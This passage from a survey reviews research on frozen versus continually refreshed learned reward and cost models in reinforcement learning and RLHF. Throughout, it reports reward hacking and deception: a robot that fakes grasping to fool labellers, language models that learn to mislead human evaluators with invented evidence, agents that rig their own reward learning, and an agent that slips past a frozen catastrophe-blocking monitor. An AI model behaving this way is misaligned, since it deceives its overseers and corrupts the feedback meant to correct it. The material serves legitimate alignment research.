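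One small study, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, froze reward models trained on labels from people other than the researchers. Eight participants each rated 100 clips from a fixed dataset on one or both of two robot tasks. They used between four and twelve grades, and often gave different grades to clips with similar true returns. New agents trained on the resulting reward models did only slightly worse than agents whose reward models came from simulated ratings. Human labels therefore don't always make a frozen reward model fail, at least on simple tasks. But the study had no condition in which people labelled new clips while the agents trained, so it can't show whether fresh human labels would have closed the remaining gap.

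### Behaviour that fools the labeller

OpenAI described a worse problem in 2017. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, and people judged its attempts from video. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it.

The reward model may have been predicting the labellers' choices accurately. Collecting more labels from the same camera angle, or retraining the model, would have reinforced the mistaken judgement that the fake grasp was good. Somebody had to notice that the grasp was fake before the researchers could fix the problem, which they did by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the labellers could judge depth more easily.

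Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the same effect in language models (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using reward models learned from human judgments. They trained another to write short programs and rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests of each program, because their evaluators also relied on a few simple tests. They then paid 35 experienced readers and ten programming students to judge outputs from before and after training, with a bonus for being right. The readers had three minutes for each answer and the students ten minutes for each program.

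| Task | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed, but the trained models were more convincing when they were wrong. On the reading task, they invented statistics or picked quotations that seemed to support a false answer. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that an evaluator wrote, whereas faulty programs from before training typically failed the first one. The students put slightly more effort into the new programs, spending more time on them and writing more tests.

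Wen and colleagues didn't retrain anything on these judgments, but the last column suggests that fresh labels from these readers would mostly have rewarded the misleading arguments. That column covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, and the readers approved about two thirds of the wrong answers it gave after training.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that faults in the training set-up caused much of this. The code cut the passages so short that, by their estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The reward models weren't given the passage, so they could reward an answer only for sounding right.

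They repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and there was no sign of reward hacking. When they removed the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The change of model or prompting may therefore have removed some of the original effect. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

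In a reply published in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team stand by their claim. They say that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real people don't have time to check long documents, and that cutting off long inputs is common in practice.

The critique makes it doubtful that ordinary training would have so large an effect, though Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The critique does not undermine the human measurements, in which evaluators who could see the whole passage still approved more wrong answers than before. A reward model that never sees the passage lacks information, much like a labeller with a single camera angle, and in both cases the remedy was to supply what was missing.

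### Agents that steer their own reward

Online labelling also lets the agent's behaviour affect how its reward function changes. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) argue in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* that an agent may exploit this.

They describe a learning process as a rule that turns a complete history $h$, meaning everything the agent did and observed, into a probability $P(R \mid h)$ for each candidate reward function $R$. The process is unriggable if the agent can't change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. Formally, the expected reward function

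$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R$$

must be the same for every policy $\pi$, and must remain so from any point in the history onwards. A process that fails this test is riggable.

A stricter condition is that the process is uninfluenceable. The right reward function then depends only on facts about the environment $\mu$, and the agent's history serves purely as evidence about those facts:

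$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

In one example, a child who will become a banker or a doctor asks a parent which to aim for, and adopts the goal that the first parent they ask recommends. Becoming a banker is worth 10 to a child who wants to be a banker, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor, because banking is easier to succeed at. Whether the child can manipulate the process depends on what the parents would say.

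| What the parents would answer | Learning process |
|---|---|
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", with equal chances | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations, with equal chances | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Riggable |

If the parents always agree, the child learns the same fact from either one. If their answers are independent, each says "banker" half the time, so the child can't improve the odds by choosing whom to ask, but that choice still determines the career when the parents disagree. In the last case, the child knows both answers in advance, so choosing a parent means choosing a career. Asking the mother leads to a reward of 10, and asking the father leads to 1.

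If asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whichever career the child ends up wanting, she is the worse choice under both the banker's reward function and the doctor's. The child still asks her, because $10 - 1 = 9$ is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can be made to produce this kind of behaviour by relabelling its reward functions, so that the agent gives up reward under every reward function it might adopt.

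They also trained agents on a small grid with a parent on each side, money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Each step gave a reward of −0.1. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned to go straight to the money without asking either of them. Without an answer, it gave each career a probability of one half, so it estimated the return at $0.5 \times 10 - 0.1 = 4.9$. Under the reward for "doctor", its return was −0.1.

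Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, which applies directly to online labelling. A reward model frozen before the agent starts gives the agent nothing to influence, so their argument supports freezing. Their own remedy is to define the reward by what people would have said if the agent had followed some fixed default policy, such as always asking the mother. The agent can still influence what people actually say, but it gains nothing by doing so. This remedy requires designers to work out a lot in advance, and online labelling is appealing because designers can't do that.

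One reply is that the Atari agents could not steer their labellers. Armstrong and colleagues assume an agent that has a model of how its actions affect the reward it will learn. The Atari agents observed only the game, not the labeller, and their learning algorithms had no model of how labels would change the reward. They also discounted distant rewards heavily. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% of an immediate one. Human labels arrived about 1.2 million steps apart, so for nearly every action, any effect on later labels came far too late to matter.

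The reply is convincing for those agents, but this kind of danger doesn't require a very capable agent. The agents on the grid used Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error, with only 36 states. They learned to avoid the parents because each state included what the agent currently believed about its reward, so they could learn from experience how asking would change that belief. A future agent that talks to its labellers, or keeps a record of their corrections, could be in a similar position.

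## Learned cost functions under constraints

With a single reward, a designer has to decide in advance how much success makes up for a given amount of harm. In the 3D arena of Rahtz and colleagues, a conventional agent earned 1 for each apple it ate and lost 1 for falling off the edge. It fell many times before it learned to avoid the edge, but raising the penalty to 5 or 10 kept training from converging.

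Constrained reinforcement learning separates harm from the task. The agent receives a reward for the task and a cost for harm or rule-breaking, and the designer sets a limit $d$ on the total cost. If $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the expected totals of reward and cost over an episode, the agent's problem is

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

A common solution trains the agent on $r - \lambda c$, the reward minus a weighted cost, and adjusts the penalty weight $\lambda$ during training:

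$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. With $d = 25$ and $\eta = 0.01$, an average cost of 35 raises the weight by 0.1, and an average cost of 15 lowers it by 0.1. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, describe $\lambda$ as a dynamic weight between performance and safety. The widely used algorithm PPO-Lagrangian works this way.

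The cost can be harder to write down than the reward. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car. Its reward can be the time taken to reach the destination, but its cost has to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtaking and everything else that other drivers might find dangerous. A cost model learns to predict this cost from people's judgments.

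### Costs that are too low or too high

An agent seeks out behaviour that a reward model overrates, but with a cost model the dangerous error is a prediction that is too low. Suppose the limit is 25 and each step in a hazard has a true cost of 1, but the cost model predicts 0.1. The agent can then spend 250 steps in the hazard before the predicted cost reaches 25, by which point the true cost is 250, ten times the limit. The adaptive weight $\lambda$ doesn't help, because it responds to the predicted cost. If the agent spends 100 steps in the hazard, the predicted cost is only 10, so $\lambda$ falls and the agent has even less reason to leave.

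If every predicted reward is a tenth of the true one, the best policy stays the same. The same error in predicted costs means the constraint permits ten times as much harm, even though the model still ranks all behaviour correctly. The constant errors that comparisons can't reveal also matter here, since subtracting 0.01 from the cost of each step lowers the total for a 1,000-step episode by 10.

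Online labelling should correct underestimates of cost better than overestimates, because the agent visits hazards that the model underrates but avoids safe shortcuts that the model wrongly marks as harmful. Continued labelling therefore tends to leave the agent more cautious than it needs to be. A frozen cost model keeps both kinds of error. But even with online labels, the agent has to enter a hazard before anyone can correct the model, which is acceptable only in a simulator or when the harm is minor.

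A classifier is more likely to make low predictions when accidents are rare. If 1% of recorded steps are unsafe, a classifier that calls every step safe is 99% accurate. Liu and colleagues therefore stored safe and unsafe steps separately and capped the ratio between them in the training data. They also refitted the classifier as their simulated robot gathered new experience.

### A frozen classifier that blocks catastrophes

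In an early test of a frozen safety model, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had a person watch every frame of a slowed-down Atari game for 4.5 hours and block catastrophic actions. A neural network learned to imitate those decisions. The frozen network then replaced the person and oversaw the agent for another 12 to 24 hours. This is stricter than a cost limit, because the network replaces the dangerous action with a safe one.

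To make missed catastrophes unlikely, the researchers first set the network to block almost anything suspicious, then relaxed it until the agent could learn the game. They accepted more false alarms as a result, which makes sense because missing a catastrophe is worse than blocking a safe action.

In Pong, a catastrophe meant moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it meant shooting one's own defences. The frozen network prevented every catastrophe in both games. In Pong, it also worked on agents with other designs, including one that had previously earned rewards for causing catastrophes. In Road Runner, where any death on the first level counted as a catastrophe, the network cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but the agent found situations that the network misjudged.

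The frozen network seems to have succeeded where a simple visual rule defined the harm. A paddle near the bottom of the screen looks much the same whoever is playing, while a character can die in many ways. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back to label more examples as the agent's behaviour changes, but their experiments had only one labelling phase.

### From labelled episodes to step costs

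RLSF (reinforcement learning from safety feedback), a method by Chirra and colleagues, alternates throughout training between collecting labels and updating both the cost model and the agent. A program divides an episode into segments, which can be as short as a single step or as long as the whole episode. An evaluator watches the episode and marks a segment as unsafe if it contains even one unsafe step. The cost model then has to infer which steps were unsafe.

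The obvious approach multiplies the predicted probabilities that each step is safe. But if every step in a 500-step episode has a 99% chance of being safe, the product is only $0.99^{500} \approx 0.7\%$. Such tiny numbers make training unstable. RLSF instead gives every step its segment's label and trains an ordinary classifier on the steps. With enough data, the predicted probability that a step is safe becomes

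$$p_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = \frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}} + n_{\text{unsafe}}},$$

where $n_{\text{safe}}$ and $n_{\text{unsafe}}$ count how often that state and action occurred in segments with each label. The cost is 1 if this probability is below one half, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a harmless doorway appears in 100 labelled episodes, and the agent crashes somewhere else in 70 of them. The doorway's estimated probability of being safe is 0.3, so it gets a cost of 1. If the agent passes through it in another 50 episodes without crashing, the probability rises to $80/150 \approx 0.53$ and the cost drops to 0. But the agent may already be avoiding the doorway, which would prevent it from collecting those 50 episodes.

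A real hazard, by contrast, never appears in a segment labelled safe, so it always gets a cost of 1. The learned cost can therefore be too high but not too low, and Chirra and colleagues prove that an agent within the limit on the learned cost is also within the limit on the true cost. The proof assumes correct labels and that every state has appeared in the labelled data. In a state that appears in no labelled segment, both counts are zero and the network has to extrapolate from other states. An agent training on a frozen cost model can move into such states, where the guarantee does not apply.

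Other work tries to infer step costs from coarse labels. *TraCeS* (2025) learns them from labels on whole trajectories. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) uses records of whether a safety monitor stopped an episode, which do not directly identify the earlier actions that caused the problem. It distributes the cost over those actions and then trains an agent entirely on the recorded data, so labelling ends before the agent starts learning.

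### Labelling only what is new

RLSF collects labels on an episode only if it contains enough new states. It uses random projections to convert each state into a short binary code, with similar states given the same code. A state counts as new if its code has not yet appeared in the labelled data. The number of episodes sent for labelling therefore falls as the agent visits fewer new states, without a preset schedule.

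The reason for selecting novel episodes is that the cost model is most likely to be wrong about states it hasn't seen, and Chirra and colleagues confirmed that it was less accurate on new episodes. In a comparison with about 2,000 labelled episodes per method and three runs each, a falling schedule beat an even one, and choosing the episodes with the most uncertain predictions beat choosing at random, but selection by novelty beat them all. However, if the cost model still underrates a hazard after someone has labelled it, the agent can spend more and more time there without triggering another request for a label.

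A program with access to the true cost supplied all the labels. The table compares RLSF, averaged over six runs, with the best single run of PPO-Lagrangian on the true cost. For the tasks with a limit of 0, the cost is the percentage of steps that broke the rule.

| Task | Limit | Episodes labelled | Return: RLSF, true cost | Cost: RLSF, true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 0 | 890 | 36.4, 45.3 | 1.9%, 0.4% |
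| HalfCheetah | 0 | 4,113 | 2,113, 2,787 | 0.06%, 0.42% |
| Walker2d | 0 | 4,170 | 2,783, 2,947 | 0.05%, 0.16% |
| Point Goal | 40 | 7,892 | 24.7, 26.2 | 35.1, 34.2 |
| Car Goal | 40 | 3,867 | 24.3, 27.4 | 41.3, 41.7 |
| Point Push | 35 | 6,409 | 2.7, 6.0 | 30.5, 26.1 |

In seven of the eleven tasks tested, RLSF came within about 80% of PPO-Lagrangian's return. In three simulated driving scenarios, it was about as safe as an agent given the true cost.

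The Goal and Push tasks needed far more labels than episodes, because the robot touches obstacles so briefly that the evaluator had to label every step. In Point Goal, the evaluator labelled 7,892 episodes of 1,000 steps each, or about 7.9 million steps. A person labelling one step per second would need three months without a break. The driving tasks also needed a label for each step, because an untrained agent drove so badly that an evaluator would have marked every longer segment as unsafe. Coarse labels collected only at the start would have been nearly useless for these tasks.

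Chirra and colleagues didn't compare RLSF with a version that stops labelling early, but they did test a cost model that keeps only the labels from roughly the last two rounds. The agent became too cautious. They suggest that the model lost what it had learned about where the real hazards were, and that the agent then avoided places the model had wrongly marked as unsafe, so it never collected the labels that would have corrected those mistakes. They didn't measure this, but the explanation fits the doorway example and is another reason to keep old labels when retraining.

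### A frozen cost model on a new robot

Chirra and colleagues also froze finished cost models from Point, a simple robot that turns and moves forwards or backwards. They used these models to train Doggo, a four-legged robot that is much harder to control, from scratch and with no new labels. In the Circle task, the robot has to travel around a circle without crossing two boundaries. In the Goal task, it has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The results are averages of three runs.

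| Task | Measure | True cost | Frozen cost model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Return | 2.69 | 2.00 |
| Circle | Steps breaking the rule | 0.63% | 0.18% |
| Goal | Return | 1.45 | 1.20 |
| Goal | Cost (limit 40) | 40.9 | 37.3 |

The frozen cost models made the new robot slightly more cautious than the true cost did. Training a new robot on a frozen model is essentially the relearning test that some learned rewards failed in Atari and HalfCheetah, but harder because the robot's body is also new.

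The choice of inputs probably explains much of the success. Chirra and colleagues left out the robot's own speed and acceleration, so the cost model received only sensor readings of the goal, obstacles and boundaries. An obstacle at a given distance gives a similar reading whether the robot rolls or walks. The agent also received the true task reward, so it couldn't get a high return just by exploiting errors in the cost model. It could gain from those errors only where a real hazard stood between it and the goal.

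But Doggo was an easy test. Even with the true cost, its return in Goal was only 1.45, while Point reached 24.7 with RLSF. A robot that can barely do the task is unlikely to find the shortcuts through hazards that a skilled one would. The result shows that a frozen cost model can transfer to a new agent, but not whether a stronger agent would exploit the model's errors.

### Frozen and finetuned cost models compared

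*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) compares the two designs directly. Its cost model learns from comparisons between episodes and from labels for whether each episode was within the limit. The model trains on 18,000 labels collected in advance, then on another 2,000 collected while the agent learns. A second version freezes the cost model after the first stage. As in RLSF, a program supplied the labels for the robot tasks.

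They argue that the usual Bradley–Terry training underestimates average costs, because one accident often leads to more, which gives a few episodes very high costs. Suppose the limit is 20, nine episodes have a cost of 10 and the tenth has a cost of 200. The average is 29, so the agent is breaking the constraint. A cost model that predicts 10 for each of the nine and 60 for the tenth matches every label, since it ranks all ten correctly and puts each on the right side of the limit. But its average is 15, so the agent appears to be safe.

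Li and colleagues' remedy is to train the model to place unsafe episodes well above the limit, by a margin called the dead zone. During the online stage, they adjust this margin until the model classifies the same share of episodes as unsafe as the labeller does. The table shows averages over five runs. The last column is for a cost model trained in the usual way, which they describe as fully online.

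| Task | Measure | True cost | Frozen | Finetuned online | Usual training, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Cost (limit 20) | 20.7 | 22.7 | 18.5 | 27.0 |
| Goal | Return | 23.5 | 24.8 | 23.4 | 24.3 |
| Push | Cost (limit 35) | 36.2 | 37.5 | 34.9 | 41.9 |
| Push | Return | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 4.1 |

With the frozen cost model, agents exceeded the limit by 14% in Goal and 7% in Push. With online finetuning, they stayed within it on average but earned a lower return. The difference in Goal is large compared with the variation between runs, but the difference in Push could be chance. These results support continued labelling, though the violations under the frozen model were far milder than the collapses in Atari.

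The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fresh labels, because the online stage also adjusted the margin and presumably gave the finetuned model 11% more labels. On the other hand, the labels collected in advance came from an agent trained on the true cost, so they covered competent behaviour near the limit. A developer without the true cost would struggle to obtain such labels, and a frozen model trained on labels from a less competent agent might have done much worse.

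The way the cost model was trained seems to have mattered more than whether labelling continued, since the frozen model led to fewer violations than the online model with the usual training. In Goal, the agent with that online model had a predicted cost almost exactly at the limit, but its true cost was 35% above it. Classification accuracy would not have revealed the problem. In a third task, Button, the usual model classified 82% of episodes correctly and the model with the dead zone 80%, but the true cost was 50.8 with the usual model and 37.5 with the dead zone, against a limit of 40.

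RLSF made the opposite error in these tests and overestimated the cost. In Goal, it predicted a cost of 89.5 when the true cost was 8.2, and its agent's return was only 5.8. Li and colleagues attribute this to labeling long segments, whereas the original RLSF experiments labeled every step in a similar task. Online labels didn't prevent either error, because both came from how the model converted labels into costs.

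### When harm and task share one model

People's comparisons usually reflect both what they want done and what they consider dangerous. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) prove that if everyone dislikes danger strongly enough, a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons will prefer every safe episode to every unsafe one. They also show that learning such a model once and adding it to the reward of any new task is a fragile safeguard, because the model learns the labellers' own goals as well.

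In one of Lin and Brown's tests, most labellers wanted a simulated runner to stay still, and they supplied ten times as many comparisons as those who wanted it to move. The reward model correctly preferred safe episodes but overrated standing still. An agent with a new task would therefore also earn reward for the old task of standing still, and its performance depended heavily on the weight given to the learned reward. They instead learn a set of skills from the comparisons, and a new agent chooses among these skills using only the new task's reward. Safety comes from restricting what the agent can do, so the agent has no learned reward to exploit.

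Rahtz and colleagues also used one reward model for both safety and the task. They trained it with the ReQueST method and froze it after two rounds of human feedback. The safety part was more reliable than the task part. Contractors had to draw the lowest possible reward as soon as the agent came close to the edge, with no values between that and zero. These labels deliberately exaggerated the danger so that a small error in the model would still leave the agent some distance from a fall.

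The agent exploited the hand-written bonus for eating apples. It sometimes walked up to an apple and turned sharply away, which made the predicted reward drop as if the apple had disappeared. It then looked back and did the same thing again.

In a second arena, a conventional agent's reward depended on the distance between two movable blocks. The agent pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward high for the rest of the episode, and barely did the task. The ReQueST agent got its reward from the frozen model, which had learned from the contractors that going near the blocks was bad. The ReQueST agent was the only kind that could do the task, although it still touched the blocks fairly often in the smallest arena.

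Rahtz and colleagues say that comparing their single reward with a learned constraint would be invaluable, but they did not test one. They also point out that a safety margin requires states that are visibly close to danger. For example, a robot holding a fragile cup above a hard floor is safe until its grip opens, so a labeller has almost no earlier moment to mark as a warning.

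## Frozen and refreshed reward models for language models

The standard way to train a language model on human preferences uses a frozen reward model, despite the Atari results. Liu and colleagues describe a procedure in which developers first train the model to imitate good answers, then fit a reward model to people's comparisons of its answers. Finally, they train the language model, which is now the policy, to score well on that reward model. People make all the comparisons before this last stage. Automatic checks of the answer have since become the usual reward in maths and code, as Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. Learned reward models remain useful for open-ended tasks such as counselling and fiction.

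One reason to freeze a reward model is the cost of labels. In Atari, 5,500 quick comparisons were enough for a run. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used 60,000 labels to teach a model to summarise articles. Labellers chose the best of four summaries at a time so that each article they read yielded more information. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls repeated rounds of labelling and retraining effective but expensive and time-consuming.

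The starting policy is also much better than the untrained agents in the games. A language model that has learned to imitate good answers already writes many decent ones, and labels on those answers may still apply after further training.

### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Developers also penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. If $\rho(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the trained policy's probability, the policy maximises

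$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in nats. At 10 nats, a typical answer is about $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$ times as likely under the trained policy as under the starting model.

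The best policy for this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reward model overrates one kind of answer by 2 and $\beta = 0.5$. Training then multiplies the odds of that answer by $e^4 \approx 55$. If the starting model writes it once in a million times, the trained policy writes it about once in 18,000 times, which hardly matters. If the starting model writes it once in a hundred times, the trained policy writes it more than a third of the time. The penalty therefore protects well against strange exploits but does little to prevent ordinary bad habits, such as padding.

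### Fresh human labels in 2019 and 2022

Ziegler and colleagues compared labels on the starting model's answers with labels collected throughout training. In the second condition, they retrained the reward model 19 times, each time from scratch on all the labels collected by then.

Fresh labels made no clear difference on two style tasks, where the model had to continue a passage in a happy or vividly descriptive way. With 5,000 labels each, people preferred the continuations from the model with fresh labels 50% and 52% of the time. On summaries, with 60,000 labels each, they preferred that model 64% of the time for forum posts (the paper's introduction gives 71%) and 65% for news articles. The summary results are noisy because repeating runs with human labellers was expensive. In the same comparisons, people preferred a model with 60,000 labels to one with 30,000 only 40% of the time on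 forum posts.

Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks needed little data because language models learn to recognise sentiment from very few examples. The penalty may also have helped. In those tasks a program adjusted $\beta$ to keep the policy 6 or 10 nats from the starting model, so the reward model didn't have to judge text very different from the early labelled samples.

Collecting labels during training caused its own problems. By the time the labelling company identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have trained on that worker's answers. Many labellers also seem to have favoured summaries copied from the article, because copying is quick to check. The final models copied whole sentences 71% of the time for forum posts and 98% for news. Ziegler and colleagues say they missed this partly because quality control was harder with live labelling. They recommended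 collecting a batch of labels, training the reward model on it, freezing the reward model while the policy trains, and then labelling the new policy's answers.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained a new reward model and a new policy about once a week. Each time, they first combined the old labels with new labels on answers from their best policies. They had found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of examples of very good answers.

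In a controlled test, they trained two assistants for helpfulness alone, with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. The first assistant's comparisons all came from early models. For the second, a third came from early models, a third from answers that a reward model had scored highly, and a third from policies trained in earlier rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant. This is the best evidence here for refreshing a language model's reward with human labels, because the amount of data was equal and people judged the outcome. But the test compares only two runs, and the second dataset was more varied as well as more recent.

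The penalty had almost no effect on this. Bai and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001, and their policies typically stayed within 100 nats of the starting policy, so the penalty typically subtracted at most 0.1 from the reward. A score difference of 0.1 corresponds to a 52.5% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary. If so, their policies stayed close to the starting policy because training stopped early enough.

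They also tested for exploitation by splitting the labels in half, training a reward model on each half, and training a policy on only one of the two models. The two models' scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit it. This test misses any error that both reward models share.

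### Four rounds with a model as the labeller

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual result of optimising a policy against a fixed reward model, in which the policy's true quality improves for a while and then often declines. Larger reward models and more labels reduce the decline.

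Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used this set-up to find out what repeated rounds add. Each of their four rounds had the same steps:

1. The latest policy, a language model with 410 million parameters, writes pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions.
2. A gold model with 7 billion parameters picks the better answer in each pair.
3. A reward model with 70 million parameters trains on the labels, starting from the same weights in every round.
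4. The reward model is frozen, and a policy trains on it for 6,000 steps.

The experiments varied which labels the reward model was trained on and where the policy started. In the first round, policies that moved more than about 200 nats from the original model collapsed to negative gold scores. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model in every round kept positive scores even at that distance. This was true whether the reward model was trained on all the labels so far, only the latest 1,000, or a sample of constant size from every round.

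The version trained on only the latest labels is the fairest test of whether fresh labels help. Its reward model had as many labels in round four as in round one, and its policy started from the same place, so the improvement must come from which answers were labelled. (Wolf and colleagues ran this version four times and the others eight.) Keeping all the labels worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats, but by round four it used about four times as many labels. The constant-size sample did only slightly better than the latest labels, so keeping everything may help mostly because it provides more labels.

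Most methods gained little after the third round, and some exploitation remained after the fourth.

The policy restarted each round, so every round was in effect a relearning test, even when all the labels came from an already trained policy. A language model may avoid the failures that McKinney and colleagues saw in HalfCheetah because it never starts untrained.

Policies that carried on from the previous round did much worse. With the constant-size sample of labels, they exploited the reward model again in round two, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four despite new labels. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy: the policy's answers had become too uniform for it to explore alternatives. The Atari agents recovered from temporary drops, but they got new labels many times during a run. The language model policy could exploit the reward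 model for 6,000 steps before anyone corrected it.

The penalty in these experiments was only 0.0001 per nat, so moving 200 nats away added a penalty of just 0.02. With a stronger penalty, a frozen reward model might have remained more reliable than the one in round one.

### Reward models that grade their own training data

Two methods from 2026 update the reward model during training without new labels from people or a larger model. They derive the new training signal from the reward model's own scores.

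In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the policy writes several answers to each prompt. An extra output of the reward model estimates the average score of the policy's answers to that prompt. Answers that score above this estimate count as good and those below it as bad, and a filter removes answers whose scores are too close to the estimate. The reward model then trains to widen the gap between the scores of good and bad answers.

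Average accuracy on six public tests of reward models rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. It reached 76.4% with further training on existing preference data, and 76.5% with the same method but a fixed policy. Fresh answers from a learning policy therefore improved accuracy by less than one percentage point over either alternative.

This procedure can't replace a labeller who disagrees with the reward model. Suppose the model gives a padded answer 3 and a concise one 1, while people prefer the concise one. If the estimated average is 2, the padded answer counts as good and the update favours it further, whereas a human label would have lowered its score. Self-grading may still help the model apply what it has already learned more consistently. But it is easy to get wrong, because a simpler version that paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers left accuracy at 76.0% or 76.1%.

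Wang and colleagues also trained new policies on the finished reward model. The table shows how often a judge model preferred each policy's answers to those of GPT-5.2. The "adjusted" rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Policy | Win rate | Original reward model, frozen | Updated during training | New policy on finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Adjusted | 16.3% | 17.9% | 20.2% |
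| Qwen2.5-3B | Raw | 24.4% | 21.6% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Adjusted | 51.7% | 53.3% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Raw | 59.8% | 62.7% | 62.4% |

The new policies did better than those trained alongside the reward model in three of the four rows, and almost as well in the fourth. This is the opposite of the HalfCheetah result and suggests that a reward model updated on one policy's answers can remain useful for another that starts from the same place.

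Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, propose R2M, a method that needs less compute. It keeps most of the reward model frozen and updates only the final scoring layer and a small added component, which takes the policy's internal activations as input along with the answer. Each training pair again consists of the answers that the reward model itself scores highest and lowest.

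With one training algorithm and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, the adjusted win rate on dialogue rose from 28.4% with a fully frozen reward model to 34.5% with R2M. On summaries of forum posts, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. Updating only the scoring layer, without the policy's activations, raised the dialogue win rate to 31.0% but lowered the summary win rate to 66.9%. Huang and colleagues describe this simpler version as better than ordinary training, but that is true only of their dialogue results. A refreshed reward model can evidently be worse than a frozen one when it is trained on its own predictions.

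Wang and colleagues also tested R2M and found much smaller gains. For Qwen2.5-3B, a policy both teams used, the adjusted win rate rose by 1.1 points and the raw rate fell by 3.4. Huang and colleagues had reported gains of 3.1 and 5.3 points with the same training algorithm. The teams used different reward models, so neither result refutes the other, but the benefit seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

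### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues keep the reward model frozen and correct its errors with separate penalties. Every five training steps, a large language model reviews 32 of the policy's recent answers and their scores, looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to score highly, and adds at most one new penalty to a list. A second language model checks every answer against the current list, and each match subtracts 0.5 from the answer's reward. A penalty comes off the list once none of the sampled answers triggers it.

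The experiments covered short stories and counselling, where the reward model was based on psychologists' judgments. Each policy had 35 billion parameters and trained for 200 steps. Language models also graded the policies on separate benchmarks. "Late" below means the average over steps 150 to 200.

| Task | Training reward | Best benchmark score | Late benchmark score | Late reward-model score |
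|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Frozen model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | With written penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories | Frozen model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories | With written penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

With the frozen reward model alone, quality rose and then fell while the reward model's score continued to climb. The decline was milder than the collapses in Atari but followed the same pattern. The large language model that wrote the penalties also graded the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured the penalised policy, but a different judge, Kimi K3, gave similar results.

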